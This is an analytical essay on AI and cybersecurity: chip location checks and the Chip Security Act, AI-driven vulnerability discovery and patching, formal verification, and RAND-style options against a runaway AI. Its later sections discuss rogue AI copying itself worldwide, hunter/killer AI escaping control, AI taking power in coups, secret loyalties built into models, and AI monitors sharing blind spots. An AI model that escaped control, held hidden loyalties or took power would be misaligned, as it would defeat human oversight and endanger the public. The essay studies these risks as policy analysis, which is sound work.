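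Nvidia has since built its own location check. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes an optional software update that would show which country a chip is in. Honest buyers could install it to prove compliance, but smugglers would have no reason to. To catch smugglers, officials would have to require the check and treat missing replies as a reason to investigate.

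Whether this would work on a large scale is disputed. IAPS found that software-only location checks seem feasible and fairly cheap. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. It adds that chips already report their temperature and power use, so reporting location would be a small change. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

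The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even a location check could compromise the systems that chips power. Software that answers outside messages does add to a chip's attack surface, but the danger depends mostly on what else the software can do. An attacker gains little by misusing software that can only sign a number, but software that can also install updates could become a route to every chip that runs it.

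### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is mainly about location. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original Senate version would have required location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of further measures such as resistance to tampering and checks on what chips compute. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the draft did not require off switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also left out consumer hardware, so many of the uses that Nvidia's post warns about, such as games consoles, seem to fall outside the bill.

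The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main terms. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to help verify whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip. The department could choose hardware, software or just periodic inspections of the buyer's site.

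Rehman, who has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections may be predictable, giving a smuggler time to move incriminating chips. The objection is reasonable, but the wording also allows surprise inspections. Inspections create less exposure because they need no new software on the chip, but they do not scale as easily.

Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defense bill. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that a package of amendments to the Senate version would include it, along with two other bills to restrict China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill and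 the Senate's had cleared committee.

On November 18, Rehman wrote that Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the defense bill, with the final text due in December. If the act became law at the end of the year with the committee's deadline, the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027.

### How far the telephone comparison holds

Telephone interception and chip controls both have to work against the wishes of the person using the equipment. Nvidia accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them. But a suspect would not agree to a wiretap, nor a smuggler to a location check, so someone else has to control these features. US wiretaps normally involve a court, the police and a carrier's employee, which makes abuse harder if each one checks the request. A chip control could also require several organizations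 to approve an action, but a chipmaker that could issue commands alone would have no such check.

An important difference between wiretaps and shutdown controls is that a wiretap has to go unnoticed to work. This secrecy also helps intruders, as in Greece, where the taps ran for about seven months. If a thief switched off a data center, everyone would notice within minutes, but the harm would already have happened. The main problem would be recovery, as it was after the CrowdStrike update.

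The controls also behave differently when they break. A control fails open if the machine keeps working without it and fails closed if the machine stops. A wiretap normally fails open, since the police lose their copy but the call continues. A location check that only reports to officials also fails open. But if the chip has to pass the check to keep running, the check becomes a shutdown control, and a network fault could stop a legitimate customer's work.

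An expiring license eventually fails closed, but its designers can choose how soon. Suppose each license lasts 90 days and chips renew theirs every 45 days. Every chip then has at least 45 days left, so an attack that takes the licensing service offline for a month would not stop any chips. If the outage lasts beyond 45 days and renewals are evenly spread, about 2% of the chips stop each day after that. The drawback is that a smuggled chip can run for up to 90 days after its last renewal.

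A remote off switch can also fail to shut a chip down. If a smuggler disconnects the chip from the network, the command never arrives and the chip keeps running. The switch may therefore do little against the smugglers it is meant to stop, while still endangering legitimate customers, whose chips stay connected.

The biggest difference may be how many machines one key can control. The Greek intruders had to alter each of four switches, and Salt Typhoon had to break into each carrier's network separately. If a chipmaker gave every chip the same command key, anyone who stole it could send commands to all of them. As with the companies that shared one security product, nothing would happen in most years, but in a bad year every chip could stop at once.

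Requiring several keys would reduce this risk. If five organizations each hold a key, a shutdown requires any three of the keys, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen each year, a thief would get three in about one year in 100,000. But a common-mode failure can remove most of that protection. If all five organizations store their keys in the same type of device, and a flaw in it has a 0.1% yearly chance of exposing them all, the risk is about 100 times higher. Giving each chip its own key has a similar weakness if the chipmaker stores all the keys in one database.

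A stolen key is also harder to replace when it is built into chips. Aqua Security took days to replace its stolen credentials, even though it could do so from its own offices. Invalidating the old key on a chip requires either a spare key installed at the factory or an update. The update channel then needs at least as much protection as the off switch, because anyone who controls the channel can choose whose commands the chip accepts.

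## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

Repairing a software flaw closes a way in for attackers and, unlike a wiretap system or an off switch, adds nothing to the machine that they could take over. In the break-even calculation, repairs prevent compromises while causing few new ones. AI can now find flaws far faster than people can, and this is the strongest case that automated defense lowers exposure. But making and installing the repairs still depends mostly on people, who are falling behind.

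### A break-in for $168

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. In December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Only eight months earlier, in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat a range that simulated a small, weakly defended company.

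Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build and secure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design, and unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429.

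Real attackers would face obstacles that the test left out. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the Institute switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might notice an attack within 15 hours, although the European Commission took five days to detect the intruder who got in through Trivy.

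Even so, an attack this cheap changes the break-even calculation for organizations that have been safe mainly because nobody bothered to attack them. If cheap attacks raised the yearly risk from 1% to 10%, the most risk a defense could add and still break even would rise from about 0.5% to 5.3%, as in the opening example. Some defenses that weren't worth having before would then be worth having.

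### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Unlike a scanner such as Trivy, a language model can find flaws that are not yet on any list of known vulnerabilities. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, Anthropic's model uses past fixes to find similar mistakes left unfixed elsewhere, looks for patterns that often cause problems, and works out which input would break a piece of code.

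A flaw the model reports may not be real, so the next step is to confirm it. This is easiest for memory flaws, which make a program read or write outside the memory it is supposed to use. A tester runs the program on the input thought to trigger the flaw, using a tool that detects such errors, and a crash confirms the flaw. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory flaws for this reason. A flaw that lets someone log in without a password is harder to confirm automatically, because it doesn't crash the program.

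AI can also patch software flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline that finds flaws, validates them, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them, and generates patches. In one run, published in November 2026, the pipeline did all this for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most servers. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine gain more access. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

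Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, adds that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws. The word "patched" in the title overstates the result, since OpenAI says in its summary only that the pipeline generated patches. Linux maintainers still have to accept each patch, and machine owners have to install it.

Most of the delay in fixing a flaw comes after its discovery. Anthropic sends many of its findings to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Many maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are volunteers. Maintainers have to design, test and release the patch, which took two weeks on average for the more serious flaws, according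 to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

### What the programs have found and fixed

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on April 7 with eleven other organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. The company gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, to search their own software for flaws. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

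Mozilla's result is the most persuasive because it is a count of flaws fixed. While testing Mythos Preview, the company found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla controls both the code and the releases, so it could release the fixes without waiting for anyone else.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and progress there has been slower. The table compares the May figures, from Anthropic and Cloud Security Alliance, with the latest figures from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

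| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the number of reported flaws waiting for a patch tripled, even though the share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

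The true backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check will be false alarms. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers may see no need to fix. On the other hand, the firms had confirmed about 4,100 flaws that apparently had not yet been sent to maintainers.

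*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) is an audit of the project after nearly five months, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, but the maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. Anthropic's dashboard also listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws, but the discrepancies are a good reason to rely more on the number of patches than on the number of discoveries.

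Some of the published flaws were in security products. Three high-severity flaws were in the code that ClamAV, a virus scanner, uses to unpack compressed files and programs. Others affected Suricata, which monitors networks for intruders, and Firecracker and runc, which isolate programs from the rest of a machine. Fixing these flaws lowers *q*, the risk that the defenses themselves add.

OpenAI's equivalent program, Daybreak, started Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits in June 2026 to help maintainers repair flaws as well as find them. In the first week, the team found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 problem reports, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them. This should produce fewer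 useless reports than sending maintainers the model's output directly, but the number of available engineers limits how many findings the program can review.

Google and Microsoft were working on this before either program began. In 2024, Google introduced Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding flaws, and in April 2025, Microsoft announced that its Security Copilot had helped find 20 flaws in open-source programs that start computers, SC Media reports.

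### Reports that pile up

Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches. They were already receiving large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI. Techzine describes a similar flood of AI-generated fixes, most of them useless. Each one takes time that maintainers could spend on real flaws, so careless use of AI can reduce security even when the code it produces never runs.

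Finding a flaw creates records that someone could steal. A finding may be in the AI company's database, an outside firm's files and a maintainer's inbox for months before a patch exists. Anthropic publishes only a hash of each new finding, so it can later show that it knew about the flaw on the date of publication without having revealed anything useful to attackers. This doesn't protect the underlying records, which become a more valuable target as the backlog of unpatched flaws grows.

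Keeping a flaw secret also doesn't stop other people from finding it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif found one using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both. Garrity counted 18 published Glasswing findings that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar models probably will too.

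### Faulty fixes and revealing ones

A fix that looks correct but introduces a new flaw is more dangerous than a useless one, which wastes a maintainer's time. If one in a hundred of the Linux patches did this, installing all 948 would close 948 flaws and open about nine. That would still be a large improvement if the new flaws were no worse than the old ones. But a single kernel update that crashes machines could do as much damage as CrowdStrike's did, so human review and staged releases matter even when the model's patches are nearly always right.

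A correct patch can also lead attackers to the flaw it repairs, as Desimone's work on a Windows fix showed. Open-source patches are public, and attackers can also use models to study past fixes and find similar mistakes. For the PHP flaws, OpenAI worked with maintainers, Wiz, Cloudflare and others to prepare protections before anyone published the details.

This weakens the case for waiting before installing updates. One release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic. In the earlier example of a one-week wait, waiting does more harm than good when the daily risk is above about 2.9% if one urgent fix is needed a year, or above about 0.6% if five are needed. A week's wait would still have stopped the malicious version of Trivy, but it would also delay more urgent fixes.

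### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join the original 50 or so. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of that group.

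Restricted access shuts out smaller defenders less than that figure suggests. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A small hospital benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, even if the hospital never uses the model. But repairing the browser doesn't fix mistakes in how the hospital set up its own network.

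Publicly available models help with some of this work. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as maintainers had patched by November among the flaws found by the whole open-source scan. The figures may cover flaws of very different severity, but they support Anthropic's explanation that companies patch flaws faster because they are repairing their own code.

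Each new partner also gives attackers another way they might get access to the model. If each has an independent 0.5% chance a year of letting an intruder use it, the chance that at least one does in a given year is about 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. Sagan's calculation about guards has the same form, and Bunn's reply applies too, because the harm depends on what one intruder can do. If the model stays on Anthropic's servers, the company can cut off a stolen login as soon as it notices the theft, but it could not take back a stolen copy of the model.

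The restriction is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI's models beat Zero Energy before the year ended. The main alternative is a public model that blocks harmful requests, but the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic has conceded that blocking suspicious traffic will hinder legitimate research and some defensive work, according to SC Media. It also lifts some of the restrictions for security professionals it has verified. Public tools do pose a risk. Suspected Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code in a 2025 campaign against about 30 organizations.

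### Proofs that a small program can check

Finding flaws one at a time never shows that none remain. Fuzzing, a common way of testing software, runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so no test can try more than a tiny share of them. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to cover every input.

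Proving mathematically that software is free of certain flaws used to be too laborious for most programs. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs built from these libraries, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

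The researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements for Claude to prove. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and in the process Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. A failed proof can point to the input that breaks the program.

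Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, but a simple program called a proof checker can verify them. It confirms that each step follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules, which doesn't require understanding what the proof is about. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker is small and is itself verified. If the model writes an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

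This requires much less trust than other AI defenses do. Planted text like the note in Friendly Fire might mislead Claude while it writes a proof, but the checker doesn't interpret documentation, so the worst result should be a failed proof. The checking also happens before release and needs no privileges on users' machines, which keeps *q* close to zero.

People still have to trust that a machine-checked proof proves the right statement. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and how to model the program. Similar problems have appeared in mathematics. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that in October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI published with its mathematical papers did not state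 the theorem that the paper claimed. The checker could not have caught those errors, because it only confirmed that each proof matched the statement in the file.

Anthropic's proofs also don't cover many kinds of attack. One of the worst flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections for billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a website, so a fake bank site would look genuine. A program that accepts a forged certificate doesn't crash, so a proof that the program never crashes would not reveal the flaw. Such a proof wouldn't have helped against the malicious version of Trivy either, since that program worked as its author intended.

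Attempting such a proof might well have caught the CrowdStrike bug, though, because a proof covering every possible rule file would have failed where the sensor read past the end of its list. The statement being proved would have had to give the correct number of values the sensor supplied, which was wrong in CrowdStrike's own checks.

The proofs also describe a particular version of a program in a particular environment. Claude worked on the compiled program, the machine instructions a chip runs, instead of the source code people write. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that this removes the need to trust the compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions. But Claude's proofs cover instructions for RISC-V chips, while far more real systems use x86. Leip describes a proof for a Linux program on x86,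 so the gap may close. For now, someone running the x86 version of a library benefits from the bugs Claude fixed but doesn't have the guarantee the proofs provide.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Donald Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary partnership among the federal government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure to find and repair software flaws. The order expressly disclaims any intent to require licenses for AI models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Trump had postponed signing a broader version in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

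A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains that, under the order, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also calls for a Treasury-led clearinghouse. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the clearinghouse would coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the findings, prioritize repairs and help distribute patches. Most of the order's deadlines fell within 30 to 60 days.

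Repairing flaws is probably the most valuable part of this work, because people now find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Coordinating the searches would also help, since maintainers waste time when several teams report the same flaw. But a clearinghouse that collects details of unpatched flaws from many companies would attract attackers, and one break-in could expose them all. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by keeping only the details it needs to rank repairs and deleting them once a patch is out.

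The order also addresses unequal access. Alston & Bird reports that it covers AI defenses, including the most capable models where appropriate, for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Even with access to a model, these organizations may still need someone to install the fixes.

### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

Anthropic expects a dangerous period while people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly, and hopes defenders will eventually gain a permanent advantage. Defenders can search their code before releasing it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. But attackers need only one working flaw and don't have to wait for a maintainer's approval. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that security should depend on proving that software has no flaws instead of racing to patch them. Galois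 specializes in formal methods, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the backlog of flaw reports in open-source projects supports its doubts about patching.

A simple calculation shows why partial progress may disappoint. Suppose defenders have fixed a share *f* of the flaws in a system, and an attacker finds *k* of the original flaws at random. The chance that at least one still works is

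1 − *f*ᵏ

If an attacker finds ten flaws at random, the chance that at least one is still unfixed is 99.9% when defenders have fixed half of all flaws, 65% when they have fixed 90%, and about 10% when they have fixed 99%. If attackers do find flaws at random, most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs, which favors proving software correct or rewriting it completely over fixing flaws one by one.

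But the repeated discoveries in PHP and Linux suggest that different searchers often find the same flaws. A second AI monitor adds little protection if it shares the first one's blind spot, but in a search for flaws, similarity helps the defender. A defender who searches first with the attacker's model can repair the flaws that the attacker would have found, so fixing half of the flaws might stop far more than half of the attacks.

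This advantage depends on defenders having a model at least as good as the attacker's, since OpenAI found that stronger models find more flaws. That is the best argument for giving defenders early access, even if the head start lasts only a few months. Defenders also have to use that time to install fixes, because the flaws their models have found are the ones attackers are most likely to find next.

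## Proposals for automated defenses against a runaway AI

Repairing software flaws would come too late if an AI system were already acting outside human control and had copied itself to computers around the world. Some researchers have considered defenses that could still stop it, but these would need very wide powers because they would have to reach every machine the AI might use. No such emergency has happened, so the evidence is limited to argument and analysis.

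*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the US research organization RAND, examines three options: disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialized AI to fight the rogue one. Vermeer chose them because they could work worldwide and the United States could conceivably carry them out alone at short notice. He assumed an extreme case, in which the AI threatens imminent catastrophe and can survive without people to maintain it. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, though he thinks they would probably be critical to any overall strategy. In an interview with Vox, he complained that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without examining them closely.

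### Electromagnetic pulses

One proposal is to destroy the computers a runaway AI runs on by detonating a nuclear weapon high above the ground. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces sudden voltages in wires and circuits below. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, so a piece of metal one centimeter long picks up 500 volts, which can ruin small components, and longer wires pick up more.

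Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the same piece of metal. Vermeer thinks data centers may be especially well shielded, while power lines are long and exposed. A pulse might therefore leave many of the AI's processors intact while cutting power to the people trying to fight it. The blackout could also deprive the AI of electricity, but nobody can know which side would be hurt more without setting off a real pulse.

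Each detonation produces a field above 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers, and a bigger bomb hardly helps. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take

(0.1 × 150 million km²) / 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

The nuclear detonations would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power to known targets would probably be better.

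### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and to coordinate its copies. One method uses the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems would probably detect the change and start reversing it automatically.

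A security extension called BGPSec could make this kind of shutdown easier. It checks that route announcements are genuine using cryptographic certificates, which depend on five regional registries. Anyone who controlled the registries' keys could make other networks reject a company's routes, so this protection against false routes also centralizes control. Few networks use BGPSec so far. In an unrepresentative 2022 survey, only 15% of participants had reviewed or tested an early version.

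Another target is the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses. Nine of the twelve organizations that run its root servers are based in the United States, so the US government would have a better chance of shutting them down. But copies of the records stored elsewhere would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numeric addresses directly. Vermeer calls DNS "a solution to a human problem," so losing it might hurt people more than the AI.

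Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical equipment, which includes more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, smaller exchanges and companies' private lines would still carry some traffic, which might be enough for a rogue AI.

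Any of these methods could disrupt banking, industrial controls, emergency services and the military. They would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from each machine without the internet to coordinate the work. Restoring the machines that CrowdStrike's faulty update had crashed took ten days, even with the internet running.

### AI that hunts AI

Vermeer considers specialized AI more likely to work than the other two options, although it is highly speculative. One version is "digital vermin," an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for both the rogue AI and the computers' owners. The other version, hunter/killer AI, would find and delete copies of the rogue AI.

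Both would have to break into other people's computers. Vermeer assumes this would be possible, because a rogue AI would presumably have the same skills. The assumption looks more plausible now than when he wrote, since two OpenAI models have taken over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

Either defense could escape control. Digital vermin would have to rewrite their own code to keep up with the rogue AI. Vermeer would ideally give them a kill switch, but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Rewriting also makes the switch unreliable, because any copies in which code changes have broken it would survive and multiply. For illustration, suppose there are 100 million copies and the switch is broken in one per million. Using it would leave 100 copies, and after 20 doublings there would be more than 100 million again, none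 with a working switch.

Hunter/killer AI would have to stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that this may be incompatible with winning. A system that has to respect limits could lose to one that has none. The hunter/killer AI might have more computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered devices. That might make up for the restrictions if ability depends mostly on computing power and the rogue AI has not already taken over data centers.

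The nearest precedent is Welchia, a self-spreading program released in 2003 that removed another one, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Its search for more computers flooded networks with traffic. Welchia involved no AI and did not rewrite itself, so it is evidence only that a program meant to clean up an infection can do damage by spreading.

The break-even formula shows how much risk of escape would be acceptable. Suppose hunter/killer AI would prevent 30% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and its escape would be as disastrous as one of them.

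| Chance of catastrophe without the defense | Highest acceptable chance that the defense causes one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 73% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% |

Even a very dangerous defense is worth trying when catastrophe is almost certain, but almost no defense of this kind is worth trying when the alarm is probably false. The decision therefore depends on diagnosing the threat correctly, which may be hard to do in time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was to work out who was responsible. A hostile government might also disguise its own attack as the work of a rogue AI.

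The last row applies to a hunter/killer AI that a government builds in advance. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 0.1%, keeping the system ready does more harm than good once its yearly chance of escape, theft or misuse is above 0.03%. Waiting until the crisis begins avoids that risk, but leaves no time to test the system.

Vermeer suggests combining the options, with specialized AI first, an internet shutdown next and electromagnetic pulses as a last resort. But a shutdown could cut hunter/killer AI off from its operators and from the machines it was supposed to clean, and a pulse could disable the data centers that gave it an advantage. Vermeer doubts that even the combination would be enough. He puts more emphasis on preventing the crisis and on agreeing with other countries beforehand how to respond.

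### Who would control the defense

Hunter/killer AI that obeyed its operators perfectly could still be dangerous, because the operators could choose other targets. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, explains why control of advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize power. Today, even dictators rely on other people. According to the report's summary, military force requires personnel, who can refuse an order. AI that replaces them removes this obstacle.

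Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. Forethought gives the example of autonomous military robots.
- A few officials could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons development, planning and persuasion.

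The report considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and warns that established democracies are at risk too.

A defense against rogue AI could create all three opportunities. It would do work that otherwise needs thousands of technicians, some of whom might object. Its developers could build a hidden loyalty into it, and secrecy would probably limit access to a few people. If those people alone decided what counted as a rogue AI, they could have the system wipe the computers of a newspaper or an opposition party and call it an emergency measure.

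The AI might also take power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for the AI to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. Even a well-intentioned government would be in a similar position if it handed emergency enforcement to an AI.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. These measures would make it harder for one group to control a defense, but sharing access also creates more places from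 which thieves could steal the systems. For hunter/killer AI, sharing the power to authorize its use would be safer than giving each organization a copy.

### Preventive surveillance

Instead of fighting a rogue AI, defenders could try to detect dangerous projects before they produce one. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, examined what such prevention might require for destructive technologies in general. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would destroy civilization by default. One of his examples is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials.

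Bostrom identifies two gaps that would leave humanity vulnerable. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems when countries have strong reasons not to cooperate. Closing the first gap would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance. In one imagined version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and human officers review anything suspicious.

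People planning mass destruction are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false, as with security alerts. In a world of 8 billion, even a system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would flag 8,000 innocent people each day.

Bostrom calls his argument a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance." He also acknowledges that such a surveillance system would give a totalitarian government a ready-made tool, even if its builders never intended that use.

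His safeguards are meant to split up that power. Several independent parties would have to permit the system to operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. The system could hide people's identities until an investigation required them, and both humans and AI would watch the officers. As with requiring several keys to shut down AI chips, a single government could control the whole system if it gained influence over all the supposedly independent parties.

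### Do similar models share weaknesses?

Buying AI from several providers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, helps less if the models all fail in the same situations. Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, measures how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

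similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A similarity of zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement. The full measure also handles questions with more than two answers and accounts for each model's confidence.

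Goel and colleagues applied this measure of similarity to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. In a separate test, nine models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This matters if one AI has to decide whether another is behaving properly, but the tests could not establish that similarity caused the higher marks.

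Later work confirms that models' errors overlap. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether 15 models could correct one another by voting. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

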